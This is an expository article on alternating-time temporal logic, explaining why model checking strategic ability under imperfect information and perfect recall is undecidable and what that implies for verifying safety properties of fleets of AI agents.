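# Undecidability of ATL model checking under imperfect information, and what it means for verifying fleets of AI agents with unknown capabilities

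## Strategic ability and how ATL expresses it

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) is a formal language for statements about what agents in a shared system can bring about, alone or in groups. For example, ATL can express the statement "The controller can keep the train out of the crossing, whatever the train does." An agent can be a program, a robot, a person or a company, as long as it has actions to choose from and its choices affect what happens next. Computer scientists use ATL for model checking, in which an algorithm takes a mathematical model of a system and a formula, and works out where in the model the formula is true.

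*Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) presents ATL as a way to express who can make something happen in a system. Older temporal logics could express only that it happens on every possible run, or on at least one. One of the paper's examples is a computer whose processors share memory. Engineers had checked that it always remains possible for a given processor to eventually read and write a memory cell. That check passes even if the processor gets access only when all the others cooperate. The stricter ATL version requires that the processor be able to get access no matter what the others do.

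The same distinction matters for a fleet of AI agents, meaning many agents deployed together, each with its own context, tools and memory. A record of good runs shows what the agents did, but not whether some group of them could delete the backups if it tried. ATL can state this question about strategies exactly. However, when agents hold different private information and remember the whole past, no algorithm answers such questions correctly for every finite model, as Dima and Ţiplea proved in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (2011).

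### Models, coalitions and strategies

ATL formulas are true or false in the states of a *concurrent game structure*. This is a model with a finite set of agents, numbered 1 to k, and a finite set of states. Each state carries a label that lists the basic facts true there, such as "the train is in the gate". Each agent has at least one available action in every state. All agents act at once, and a transition function δ maps the current state and their joint action to exactly one next state:

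δ(q, a₁, …, aₖ) = q′

Turn-taking is the special case in which only one agent at a time has more than one action. The model has no randomness, so if the real system involves chance, the modeller can add an agent, usually called the environment, that chooses the outcomes of chance events. A guarantee must then hold for every possible outcome, including improbable ones.

Take a game with two players and an environment. The environment draws a bit, 0 or 1, which only agent 1 sees. Agent 1 may raise a flag or leave it down, and agent 2 sees the flag. Then the flag comes down. Agent 2 now faces two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and must press the one that matches the bit. Written as a concurrent game structure, the game has eleven states:

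- *start*, where the environment chooses;
- *drawn-0* and *drawn-1*, where agent 1 chooses;
- *up-0*, *up-1*, *down-0* and *down-1*, which record the flag and the bit;
- *press-0* and *press-1*, where the flag is down again and agent 2 chooses;
- *won* and *lost*, where the game stays for ever.

A *coalition* is any set A of agents whose joint ability is in question. A *strategy* for one agent is a function that assigns an available action to every finite history, meaning every sequence of states the game may have passed through so far. A *joint strategy* for A consists of one strategy for each member. Once the members of A have fixed their strategies, many infinite paths are still possible, because agents outside A may take any available action at any time. These paths are the *outcomes* of the joint strategy.

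The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true in state q if A has a joint strategy such that every outcome from q satisfies ψ. The order matters: A commits first, and the strategy then has to survive everything the others might do. In ATL, ψ takes one of three forms:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩○φ (next): A can make φ true in the next state.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩□φ (always): A can keep φ true now and for ever.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ₁ U φ₂ (until): A can make φ₂ true at some point, and keep φ₁ true until then.

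Logicians write ◇φ, "eventually φ", for the until-formula whose first part is trivially true. So ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩◇*won* means that agents 1 and 2 can win the button game whatever the environment draws. This is a reachability goal, because the agents must reach a state where *won* holds. A safety goal has the form □¬*bad* and requires them to avoid every state where *bad* holds.

If the coalition is empty, no agent has a strategy to follow, so every path counts as an outcome and ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□φ means that φ always holds, whatever the agents do. Formulas can also be nested. In the train model of Alur and colleagues, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□(*in gate* → ⟨⟨*controller*⟩⟩○ *out of gate*) means that whenever the train is in the gate, the controller can force it out in one step.

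### What a model checker takes in and returns

A model checker for ATL takes a finite model and a formula, and returns the set of states in which the formula is true. If every agent sees the full state, the algorithm is short and relies on one operation, Pre(A, X). This gives the states from which A can force the next state into a set X, meaning that A's members have a choice of actions that leads into X whatever the others do. To find where A can reach a goal, the algorithm starts with the goal states and repeatedly adds Pre of the current set until no new states appear. For a safety goal, it starts with all the safe states and repeatedly removes those from which A cannot force the next state to stay in the set, until there are none left to remove.

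In the button game with full sight, the set for ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩◇*won* begins as {*won*}. Round one adds *press-0* and *press-1*, because agent 2 can press the matching button in each. Round two adds the four flag states, and round three adds the two drawn states. Round four adds *start*, because both of the environment's draws lead into the set. Round five adds nothing, so the algorithm stops and returns every state except *lost*.

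Alur and colleagues proved that this procedure runs in time proportional to m·ℓ, where m is the number of transitions in the model and ℓ is the length of the formula. The problem is therefore solvable in polynomial time, which computer scientists usually consider tractable. But m can be very large because it counts every joint action in every state. Thirty agents with two actions each give more than a billion transitions out of a single state. The polynomial bound also applies to the *explicit* model, with every state written out. Engineers usually describe models with variables and rules, and forty yes/no variables can stand for about a trillion states. Relative to the size of such a *succinct* description, the running time can be exponentially higher.

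### Private information and memory

Full sight is a generous assumption. To drop it, the modeller adds for each agent i a relation ∼ᵢ between states, where q ∼ᵢ q′ means that agent i cannot tell q from q′. The agent must have the same actions available in both, or the list of options would give the difference away. Two histories look the same to agent i if they have equal length and agent i cannot tell them apart at any step. A strategy σᵢ is *uniform* if it respects this:

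if h ∼ᵢ h′, then σᵢ(h) = σᵢ(h′).

Without this condition, the definition of ability would admit strategies that the agents cannot carry out. "Press the matching button" is a valid function from states to actions, but agent 2 cannot follow it without seeing the bit.

Agents can differ in memory as well as in what they observe. An agent with *perfect recall* may base its action on the entire sequence of its observations, while a *memoryless* agent may use only the current one. Schobbens (2004), in *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall*, studied ATL for agents with a given memory. Combining the two distinctions gives four cases, which Bulling and Jamroga (2013), in *Comparing variants of strategic ability*, treat as canonical. The literature abbreviates them with I or i for perfect or imperfect information, and R or r for perfect recall or none, so "iR" stands for agents with imperfect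 information and perfect recall.

Suppose agent 1 sees everything in the button game. Agent 2 sees the game's stage and whether the flag is up, but never the bit. The question is whether ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩◇*won* is true in *start*.

| | Perfect recall | Memoryless |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | can win | can win |
| Imperfect information, with flag | can win | cannot win |
| Imperfect information, no flag | cannot win | cannot win |

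With perfect information, agent 2 presses 0 in *press-0* and 1 in *press-1*. It needs neither the flag nor memory, and ⟨⟨{2}⟩⟩◇*won* is true without agent 1's help.

Under perfect information, memory never changes whether an ATL formula is true. A coalition that can reach a goal or stay safe can do so by looking only at the current state. Bulling and Jamroga extend this known result to models with infinitely many states. They also show that it fails for the richer language ATL\*, which allows a coalition several temporal goals at once. For example, a robot that must both clean and deliver a parcel may have to choose differently on two visits to the same state, which a memoryless robot cannot do even with perfect information.

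Now agent 2 cannot see the bit, and both agents have recall. Agent 1 raises the flag exactly when the bit is 1. Agent 2 presses 1 if it remembers a raised flag and 0 otherwise. Every outcome of these strategies ends in *won*. Both strategies are uniform because agent 1 acts on a bit it can see and agent 2 acts on an observation it made one step earlier.

This works only if agent 1 is in the coalition. In ⟨⟨{2}⟩⟩◇*won*, agent 1 counts as an opponent and may leave the flag down whatever the bit is, so agent 2 has to guess.

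If agent 2 has no memory, the pair cannot guarantee a win. The flag is down in both *press-0* and *press-1*, so agent 2 can't tell the two states apart, and a uniform memoryless strategy must assign the same button to both. The environment can then draw the other bit. Agent 1's signal doesn't help, because agent 2 can't remember it when choosing a button.

The amount of memory an agent needs depends on the model. In the button game, remembering the last two observations is enough. If there were a few idle steps between the flag and the button, agent 2 would have to remember further back. *Approximating Perfect Recall when Model Checking Strategic Abilities* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Malvone, 2018) uses a similar coin game to show that, for any two memory lengths, there is a model in which the player can win with the longer memory but not with the shorter.

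Even a coalition with no opponents may be unable to bring about a good run that exists, because its members can forget what they have done. Bulling and Jamroga describe an absent-minded husband who must kiss his wife exactly once in the morning, since no kiss makes her angry and a second one makes her suspicious. Kissing her once would be safe, but he cannot tell whether he has already done so, and therefore no memoryless strategy produces exactly one kiss.

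In the final case, agent 2 has its memory back but there is no flag. Agent 1 can't affect anything agent 2 observes, so agent 2's whole history looks the same for both bits and perfect recall doesn't help. A uniform strategy must assign the same button to both histories, so it fails when the environment draws the bit that requires the other button.

With the flag, the agents can win using either "raise for 1" or "raise for 0", provided that agent 2 reads the flag the same way. If they pick opposite conventions, they lose every time. The formula ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩◇*won* is true because at least one matching pair of strategies exists, but ATL doesn't describe how the agents settle on the same pair. Bulling and Jamroga point out that the semantics assumes they do. Assuming perfect coordination is cautious when the coalition might cause harm, but it can overstate the ability of a coalition that is supposed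 to prevent harm.

### Whose information counts

Uniformity constrains only the members of the coalition. In the definition of outcomes that Dima and Ţiplea use, an agent outside the coalition may take any action available in the current state, whether or not it could know that the action was a good one. The truth of ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩◇*won* therefore doesn't depend on whether the environment draws blindly or with full knowledge of both players' plans. The coalition's strategy has to win on every path, including those where a blind environment happens to make the worst draw for the players.

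This puts the coalition at no disadvantage against opponents with recall, although it seems to let them observe more than they really can. Uniformity requires the same action only after indistinguishable histories of the same length, and a single path contains just one history of each length. So for any path that an all-seeing opponent could produce, an opponent with partial observation and recall has a uniform strategy that could produce it too.

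To evaluate a formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ where ψ contains no ability formula, a modeller needs to know what the members of A observe and remember. The model can omit what the other agents observe, but it must still list every action they can take.

### "Cannot force" and "can prevent"

Suppose B is a group of agents under suspicion. Two reassuring claims about it sound nearly alike:

- ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩◇*harm*: B has no strategy that guarantees harm.
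- ⟨⟨rest⟩⟩□¬*harm*: the agents outside B have a joint strategy that guarantees no harm.

If the agents outside B have a strategy that prevents harm, then B has no strategy that ensures it. Otherwise, both groups could play their strategies at once, and the resulting path would have to both contain harm and not contain it.

When agents move simultaneously, a group may be unable to force a goal even though the others cannot prevent it, and this can happen even if every agent sees the full state. Alur and colleagues give a one-step game in which two players each pick 1 or 2, and a fact p becomes true if the picks are equal. Player 1 cannot force p, because player 2 may pick the other number. Player 2 cannot prevent p either, because player 1 may pick the same number. If agents take turns and see the full state, then in every state either a group can force its goal or the others can prevent it.

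When agents have private information, one side's inability to force an outcome does not imply that the other side can prevent it, even in a turn-based game. In the button game without the flag, only one agent at a time has a choice. Let B be the environment and let harm be the state *lost*. The environment cannot force a loss, since agent 2 may press the right button by luck. Agents 1 and 2 cannot prevent a loss either, since any button they settle on is wrong for one of the two bits. So ¬⟨⟨*environment*⟩⟩◇*lost* is true and ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□¬*lost* is false.

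Proving that B cannot force harm therefore does not prove that anyone can prevent it. If the environment chose its bit by flipping a fair coin and agent 2 pressed at random, the players would lose half their games, even though the environment cannot force a loss. Proving that B cannot force harm may still be useful, for instance as evidence that B has no reliable plan of attack. But a safety case that requires harm never to occur needs the prevention formula, or the stronger ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬*harm*, which requires that no run contains harm.

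### Having a strategy and knowing it

Imperfect information makes ability ambiguous in one more way. If the button game starts in *press-1*, with no history to draw on, the uniform strategy "press 1" wins, but agent 2 cannot know this because it cannot tell *press-1* from *press-0*. Bulling and Jamroga call the ability *objective* if some uniform strategy succeeds from the actual state, and *subjective* if one such strategy succeeds from every state that the coalition's members cannot rule out. Agent 2 has the objective ability here but not the subjective one. A cleaning robot that runs its manufacturer's program is in a similar position, since the program may work even if the robot could not find or check it. If the game begins in a state that no member of the coalition confuses with any other, such as *start*, the coalition has either both kinds of ability or neither.

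They can disagree again inside nested formulas. The standard semantics evaluates an inner formula as if the game began in the state reached, so agents with perfect recall lose what they learned on the way. Bulling, Jamroga and Popovici, in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities*, show this with a shell game in which a shuffler places a ball under one of two open shells and then closes them. On the subjective reading, the guesser can win from the beginning. Yet the shuffler can also bring about a state in which, under the standard semantics, the guesser has no winning strategy, even though the guesser saw where the ball went. They fix this by evaluating formulas over whole histories, which changes nothing for objective ability.

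### What the cases cost

With perfect information, ATL model checking takes polynomial time, with or without recall. For memoryless agents with imperfect information it is harder but still decidable: Jamroga and Dix, in *Model Checking Abilities under Incomplete Information Is Indeed Δ2P-complete*, settled its exact level after first having placed it elsewhere. Computer scientists sort decidable problems into classes by the time an algorithm needs as the input grows. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. Five classes matter for the variants of ATL:

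- **PTIME**: an algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the input.
- **Δ2P**: a polynomial-time algorithm solves it with the help of an oracle for NP, that is, a subroutine that instantly answers any question whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs.
- **EXPTIME**: an algorithm solves it in time exponential in a polynomial of the input size.
- **NEXPTIME**: every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.
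- **P^NEXP**: a polynomial-time algorithm solves it with the help of an oracle for NEXPTIME.

Each class contains the ones listed before it, and EXPTIME is provably larger than PTIME. Every problem in these classes has an algorithm that eventually stops with the right answer, however much time or memory it needs. Model checking ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall has no such algorithm, so it lies outside all five classes.

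## Why no algorithm can decide joint ability under private information

Alur and colleagues stated this result as a theorem about games in which players take turns and every member of the coalition can observe the facts in its goal. Instead of a proof, they cited a 1997 personal communication from the computer scientist Mihalis Yannakakis, who had shown that no algorithm can decide whether a team with incomplete information can force a game into a goal state. Yannakakis never published the argument, and other authors repeated the result on trust for more than a decade. Dima and Ţiplea wrote out the first full proof in 2011, for a safety goal rather than the reachability goal Yannakakis had used.

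Two older undecidability results do not cover plain ATL, as Jamroga explains in a monograph on logics for multi-agent systems. Peterson and Reif showed in 1979 that no algorithm can solve certain games for teams with private information. Turing machines define the rules of these games, and such rules can require counting. For example, the opponent might write any number of circles on a tape, and the team would win by writing exactly as many hash signs. A finite model with some states marked as winning cannot express that condition. Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that no algorithm can decide whether separate processes can jointly meet a specification in linear temporal logic, a language for properties of whole runs. Their proof relies on specifications that have no equivalent in ATL.

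### A game that runs a Turing machine

Dima and Ţiplea start from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given Turing machine halts when it starts on a blank tape. A Turing machine is a minimal mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that stands on one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A rule δ(q, x) = (q′, y, R) means that in state q, with the head on symbol x, the machine writes y, moves the head one cell to the right and enters state q′. A rule with L moves the head left. The machine halts when no rule applies, and Dima and Ţiplea also count a left move from the leftmost cell as halting. Since Turing's work of 1936, mathematicians have known that no algorithm can solve the halting problem for every machine.

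The proof gives an algorithm that turns any machine M into a concurrent game structure with three agents. In its initial state, the formula ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□*ok* is true exactly when M never halts. The fact *ok* holds in every state except one, called *error*, so the formula means that agents 1 and 2 can keep out of *error* forever. If an algorithm could model check ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall, we could solve the halting problem by building the game and checking the formula, so no such algorithm exists.

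A finite model can represent a tape of unlimited length because the tape is spread across many possible runs, with no single state or run containing all of it. Once agents 1 and 2 have fixed their strategies, the possible runs form a tree that branches only where agent 3 has a choice. Level n of the tree holds the states the game could be in after n moves. From level 3 on, every second level, read from left to right, is one configuration of the machine: the tape, the head's position and the internal state. In any single run, agent 3 picks one place on the tape, and the rest of the run is the history of that place. Agents 1 and 2 need a strategy that works whichever place agent 3 picks, so it must be correct for every place on the tape.

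The states of the game, with names simplified from the paper, are these:

- *start*, and then *wait*, *launch* and *edge* for the run at the left edge of the tape;
- *new cell* and *new gap*, where agent 3 decides whether to stop here or go further along the tape;
- *x*, a cell that holds the symbol x while the head is elsewhere;
- *q x*, a cell that holds x and has the head on it, with the machine in state q;
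- *gap*, the boundary to the right of a cell;
- *q→q′ R* and *q→q′ L*, a gap that the head is crossing to the right or to the left;
- *error*.

Agents 1 and 2 can each stay idle, play *begin*, or play one of the head moves "q→q′ R" and "q→q′ L" from the machine's rules. Every joint action leads to *error* except the following.

| Current state | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *start* | idle | idle | *wait* or *new cell* (agent 3 chooses) |
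| *wait* | idle | idle | *launch* |
| *launch* | idle | begin | *edge* |
| *edge* | idle | idle | *edge* |
| *new cell* | idle | idle | *B* (a blank cell) or *new gap* (agent 3 chooses) |
| *new gap* | idle | idle | *gap* or *new cell* (agent 3 chooses) |
| *x* | idle | idle | *x* |
| *B* | idle | begin | *q₀ B* |
| *x* | idle | q→q′ R | *q′ x* |
| *x* | q→q′ L | idle | *q′ x* |
| *q x*, if δ(q, x) = (q′, y, R) | q→q′ R | idle | *y* |
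| *q x*, if δ(q, x) = (q′, y, L) | idle | q→q′ L | *y* |
| *gap* | idle | idle | *gap* |
| *gap* | q→q′ R | idle | *q→q′ R* |
| *gap* | idle | q→q′ L | *q→q′ L* |
| *q→q′ R* | idle | q→q′ R | *gap* |
| *q→q′ L* | q→q′ L | idle | *gap* |

The list of transitions in the 2011 paper mistakenly has agent 1 make the left move at the head's cell. The strategies later in the paper give that move to agent 2, as does *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli, Dima and colleagues, 2020), which reuses the construction.

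### Which runs look alike

Agent 1 can tell only whether the current state is *new cell*, and agent 2 can tell only whether it is *new gap*. With perfect recall, each agent remembers when it detected its state and how many moves have passed since.

The run that ends up in cell 1 passes through *new cell* at level 1. To get to gap 1, a run passes through *new cell* at level 1 and *new gap* at level 2. Cell 2 comes after a further *new cell* at level 3, gap 2 after a further *new gap* at level 4, and so on along the tape. Agent 1 therefore gets the same signals in cell n as in gap n, the gap to its right. Agent 2 gets the same signals in gap n as in cell n+1. It also can't tell the edge from cell 1, because it gets no signal in either. The lookalikes form a chain, in which the subscript gives the agent that confuses the two neighbours:

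edge ∼₂ cell 1 ∼₁ gap 1 ∼₂ cell 2 ∼₁ gap 2 ∼₂ cell 3 ∼₁ …

Under a uniform strategy, each agent must act the same way at both ends of its links. If agent 1 makes a head move in cell 1, it makes the same move at the same time in gap 1. If agent 2 then has to react in gap 1, it reacts the same way in cell 2. These constraints move the head along the tape step by step.

### A run in full

Take a machine with the rules δ(q₀, B) = (q₁, a, R) and δ(q₁, B) = (q₂, b, L). On a blank tape it goes through the configurations

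q₀B ⇒ a q₁B ⇒ q₂ab,

where the machine's state stands just before the symbol under the head. If agents 1 and 2 avoid *error*, the tree of runs looks like this:

| Level | Edge | Cell 1 | Gap 1 | Cell 2 | Gap 2 | Cell 3 | Gap 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *start* | | | | | | | |
| 1 | *wait* | *new cell* | | | | | | |
| 2 | *launch* | *B* | *new gap* | | | | | |
| 3 | *edge* | *q₀ B* | *gap* | *new cell* | | | | |
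| 4 | *edge* | *a* | *q₀→q₁ R* | *B* | *new gap* | | | |
| 5 | *edge* | *a* | *gap* | *q₁ B* | *gap* | *new cell* | | |
| 6 | *edge* | *a* | *q₁→q₂ L* | *b* | *gap* | *B* | *new gap* | |
| 7 | *edge* | *q₂ a* | *gap* | *b* | *gap* | *B* | *gap* | *new cell* |

For the first two moves both agents stay idle while agent 3 makes its choices. At level 2, the state *launch* requires agent 2 to play *begin*. Agent 2 can't tell this run from the one in cell 1, so it plays *begin* there as well, and the head appears on cell 1. In the third run of that level, agent 2 has just seen *new gap*, so it stays idle. Level 3 now reads q₀B.

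The first rule moves the head right. In cell 1, the only safe joint action is for agent 1 to play q₀→q₁ R while agent 2 stays idle, which leaves the symbol a in the cell without the head. Agent 1 can't tell gap 1 from cell 1, so it plays q₀→q₁ R there too, and the gap enters the crossing state. At level 4, only agent 2 can bring gap 1 safely out of that state, by playing q₀→q₁ R. Agent 2 can't tell gap 1 from cell 2, so it must play the same action in cell 2, where it puts the head on the blank that agent 3's branching has just created. Level 5 therefore contains the configuration a q₁B.

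The second rule moves the head left, and the agents swap roles. Agent 2 plays q₁→q₂ L in cell 2, which leaves a b there. It therefore also plays q₁→q₂ L in gap 1, which enters the crossing state. At level 6, agent 1 has to play q₁→q₂ L in gap 1. It can't tell gap 1 from cell 1, so it plays the same action in cell 1, and the head lands on the a. The configuration at level 7 is q₂ab, followed by a blank that the machine hasn't reached. In every run not mentioned here, both agents stay idle throughout.

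Each step of the machine takes two levels, which also add one cell to the tape, so the head never runs out of tape on the right.

If the machine has no rule for state q₂ and symbol a, it has halted, and no joint action is safe in cell 1. If it has a rule that moves left, agent 2 must play the left move in cell 1 and therefore also at the edge, where only idling is safe. In both cases, agents 1 and 2 cannot avoid *error* at level 8. In general, if the machine halts after t steps, they cannot avoid *error* at level 2t + 4.

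### Why the agents have to simulate the machine honestly

The rules stop agents 1 and 2 from surviving by making the head disappear or putting it somewhere harmless. In a cell with the head, idling is unsafe, and the only safe head move takes the head across the neighbouring gap. In a cell without the head, agent 1 can safely play only left moves. But agent 1 can't tell this cell from the gap to its right, where only right moves are safe for agent 1 unless the head is already crossing the gap leftwards. Agent 2 has the mirror-image problem with the gap to the left. Any false move therefore leads to *error* in one of two runs that the agent can't tell apart.

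Dima and Ţiplea use this to prove both directions of the equivalence. If M never halts, agents 1 and 2 can each simulate M privately, work out when the head crosses the part of the tape they could be in, and act at that moment, so no run reaches *error*. Conversely, if some strategy keeps every run out of *error*, induction on the levels shows that level 3 holds the initial configuration and each later odd level holds the successor of the one before. M therefore always has a next step and never halts. Belardinelli and colleagues add that the winning strategy is unique when it exists.

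### Where the difficulty comes from

The agents' strategies are easy to compute, but whether they work forever is undecidable. To choose an action at level n, an agent simulates about n/2 steps of the machine and checks where the head is. Dima and Ţiplea point out that such strategies are *primitive recursive*, which means that a program can compute them using only loops whose number of rounds is fixed before they begin. Such programs always stop, and most everyday computations can be written this way.

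The undecidability has been attributed to the way the two indistinguishability relations interlock, which transfers information from one run to another. A small change to the game supports this explanation. If agent 2 can see *new cell* as well as *new gap*, it can tell the edge from cell 1, so it can play *begin* only at the edge and idle everywhere else. If agent 1 idles too, the head never appears, and every run stays safe forever whatever the machine is. The question becomes trivial, although the rules, the goal and agent 1's observations haven't changed. The undecidability needs two agents, each of which sees something the other doesn't. For coalitions of one agent, the problem is decidable.

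### Acting only on common knowledge

If undecidability comes from agents acting on different information, making them act on the same information might remove it. A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone in it knows the fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Common knowledge cannot distinguish two runs if they are linked by a chain of runs in which each run looks the same as the next to at least one agent. The chain can be any length, and the agent can differ from link to link. *Model-Checking Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge Is Undecidable* (Diaconu and Dima, 2011) studies a version of ATL in which an agent must choose the same action in all runs linked this way.

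Under this rule, the game described above is easy to decide. The chain connects all the runs on a level, so agent 2 must act the same way in all of them. But at level 2 it would have to begin in *launch* and idle in *new gap* to win, so the pair loses whatever the machine is.

However, model checking for the common-knowledge version is also undecidable, and Diaconu and Dima needed a different game to prove it. In their game each agent has only one action, so there are no strategies to choose between. A single run spells out a whole configuration from left to right, or a whole transition between two configurations. Agent 1 cannot tell a configuration apart from the transitions that lead out of it, and agent 2 cannot tell a transition apart from the configuration it leads to. A chain of runs, each indistinguishable from the next to one of the agents, connects the initial configuration to a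 halting one exactly when the machine halts. To evaluate an ability formula, a model checker has to consider every run in the chain, so it would have to solve the halting problem before comparing any strategies.

The exact border between decidable and undecidable model checking is still unclear for some related logics. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) studies a language for describing what agents know about one another's strategies. Model checking is decidable for the basic language, but whether it remains decidable when common knowledge is added is an open question.

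### All models and one model

Undecidability is a property of a class of inputs, and here the class is narrow. The formula is always ⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩□*ok*, there are only three agents, and each member of the coalition has one yes/no observation. Only the size and rules of the model vary. Using simpler ATL formulas or limiting the number of agents to three therefore doesn't make verification decidable.

For any one model, the formula is either true or false, and one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" gives the right answer. The theorem doesn't exclude finding out which. Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate the construction with a machine that has three states and the tape symbols B and a:

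| | on B | on a |
|---|---|---|
| q₀ | write a, go right, enter q₁ | write B, go right, enter q₁ |
| q₁ | write a, go right, enter q₂ | write B, go left, enter q₀ |
| q₂ | write B, go left, enter q₀ | write a, go right, enter q₂ |

After three steps this machine is in state q₀, with the head on an a in cell 2 and only blanks to the right. Three steps later it is in the same situation one cell further along, and the pattern repeats forever. So the machine never halts, and agents 1 and 2 can stay safe forever in the game built from it. This short argument proves that the formula is true in this model, but no single method produces such an argument for every model in which the formula is true.

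The same construction also rules out a general test for whether two models are interchangeable. Belardinelli and colleagues compare the machine's game with a small fixed game in which agents 1 and 2 stay safe by always playing the same action. They show that the two games are equivalent for the coalition, in a sense based on common knowledge, exactly when the machine never halts. An engineer may be able to prove that a particular simpler model is a faithful replacement for a large one, but no algorithm can check every proposed replacement.

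### Searching level by level

A verifier can still search for strategies. For a safety goal, it checks at each depth n = 1, 2, 3 and so on whether the coalition has a uniform joint strategy that avoids every bad state for n moves. There are finitely many histories of that length and finitely many actions, so a program can try every strategy. If none works at some depth, the coalition lacks the ability, because a strategy that is safe forever would also be safe for n moves.

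If the coalition lacks the ability, the search will eventually reach a depth n at which no uniform joint strategy keeps the coalition safe for n moves. This follows from König's lemma, which states that an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children contains an infinite branch. Here the nodes at depth n are the uniform joint strategies that keep the coalition safe for n moves, and the children of a node are the strategies that extend it by one move. Every node below the root has a parent, because removing the last move from a safe strategy leaves a safe strategy. Each node has finitely many children. If the coalition could stay safe for n moves for every n, perhaps with a different strategy each time, the tree would be infinite and would have an infinite branch. The strategies along that branch would combine into one strategy for all time. That strategy would be uniform,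 because indistinguishable histories have the same length and so are covered by the same strategy on the branch. It would also be safe, because a bad state would have to appear after some finite number of moves. The coalition would therefore have the ability.

For a safety goal, the search can refute an ability but cannot in general confirm it. While the search is still running, the verifier can't tell whether the coalition is safe forever or will fail at a depth not yet reached. No algorithm can compute a sufficient search depth for every model, because searching to that depth would then decide the problem, which the theorem rules out.

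A second search for confirmations could run alongside the first. It would list strategies that need only a fixed amount of memory and test each one, which is a decidable check on a finite system. This would settle some further models but miss others in which the agents do have the ability. In the game for the three-state machine above, the agents must wait after a cell is created until the head arrives, and from the third cell on, each further cell makes this wait four moves longer. An agent gets no signals while it waits, so with k memory states it starts to repeat itself within k moves. It then either never acts or keeps acting for ever, and in distant cells the strategy fails either way. A winning strategy therefore needs unlimited memory, even though it is easy to prove on paper that one exists.

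For a reachability goal, by contrast, the search is sure to end if the coalition has the ability, but may run forever if it doesn't. If the coalition has a strategy that reaches the goal on every run, König's lemma, applied to the tree of runs, implies that there is a depth by which all the runs have reached it. The search will eventually find that depth and confirm the ability.

This limits the reassurance an algorithm can give about a suspect group B. The claim that the others can prevent harm, ⟨⟨rest⟩⟩□¬*harm*, asserts an ability to stay safe. The claim that B cannot force harm, ¬⟨⟨B⟩⟩◇*harm*, denies an ability to reach a goal. If the coalition in the formula has two or more members with private information, a search by depth can show that either claim is false but cannot in general show that it is true. The stronger claim ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩□¬*harm* says that harm never occurs, whatever the agents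 do. It involves no strategies, so an algorithm can check it by exploring the states the system can reach.

### Fixed numbers of moves

If the question concerns only the next n moves, for an n chosen in advance, the same exhaustive search can decide it. The number of strategies to search grows very fast with n. An agent that observes one yes/no fact before each move can receive 62 different observation sequences of length one to five. If it can choose between two actions after each sequence, it has 2⁶² strategies for five moves, more than four quintillion. Practical algorithms need not try them one by one, but some of the difficulty remains even for a single move.

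Jamroga reports that one-move abilities of coalitions with up to two members can be checked in polynomial time. With three or more members the problem is NP-complete, even for formulas with only one ability operator. The proof encodes the puzzle of choosing truth values for variables so that every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or not x₂", is true. The model has one state for each entry in each clause. Agent 1 can't tell apart the states that belong to the same clause, and picks one entry per clause. Agent 2 can't tell apart the states that concern the same variable, and picks one truth value per variable. The coalition fails if agent 1 picks the entry of the actual state and agent 2's value makes that entry false. Agent 3 can't tell any of these states apart, so on the subjective reading of ability the strategy has to work in all of them. Such a strategy exists exactly when the puzzle has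 a solution.

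## Decidable cases that restrict who observes what

The Turing machine game needs two coalition members who each see something the other misses. Several conditions on what agents observe make model checking decidable, even though the agents remember everything. The algorithms for these cases extend the one for single-member coalitions.

### One agent and the states it cannot rule out

Consider an example game with four states: *start*, *lock-A*, *lock-B* and *open*. In *start*, the environment fits a door with one of two locks, which moves the game to *lock-A* or *lock-B*. In each later round, the agent tries key a or key b. The right key moves the game to *open*, where it stays, and the wrong key changes nothing. The agent can see whether the door is open but can't tell the locks apart. Can it be sure of opening the door?

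An algorithm can find out by tracking K, the set of states the game might be in, given everything the agent has seen and done. If the agent plays x and then observes o, the next set is

K′ = {q′ : q′ looks like o, and q′ can follow some state in K when the agent plays x}.

From {*start*} the game moves to {*lock-A*, *lock-B*}. After that, the keys have these effects:

| Current set | Key a leads to | Key b leads to |
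|---|---|---|
| {*lock-A*, *lock-B*} | {*open*} or {*lock-B*} | {*open*} or {*lock-A*} |
| {*lock-A*} | {*open*} | {*lock-A*} |
| {*lock-B*} | {*lock-B*} | {*open*} |

These sets are the states of a new game, in which the opponents choose wherever the table lists two outcomes. The agent always knows which set it is in, so the new game has perfect information and the usual algorithm works. The algorithm begins with {*open*}, adds {*lock-A*} and {*lock-B*} in the first round, {*lock-A*, *lock-B*} in the second and {*start*} in the third. So the agent can be sure of opening the door by trying key a and then, if the door stays shut, key b. A memoryless agent can't do this, because it has to use the same key every time.

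For a safety goal, the agent must avoid every set that contains a bad state. Reachability goals need extra care if the agent can't see when it has reached the goal, because runs that look alike may reach it at different times. *Model-Checking an Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Knowledge, Imperfect Information, Perfect Recall* (Dima, Enea and Guelev) handles this by tracking two sets. The first contains all the states the game might be in, and the second contains only those it might be in without having reached the goal. The agent has succeeded once the second set is empty.

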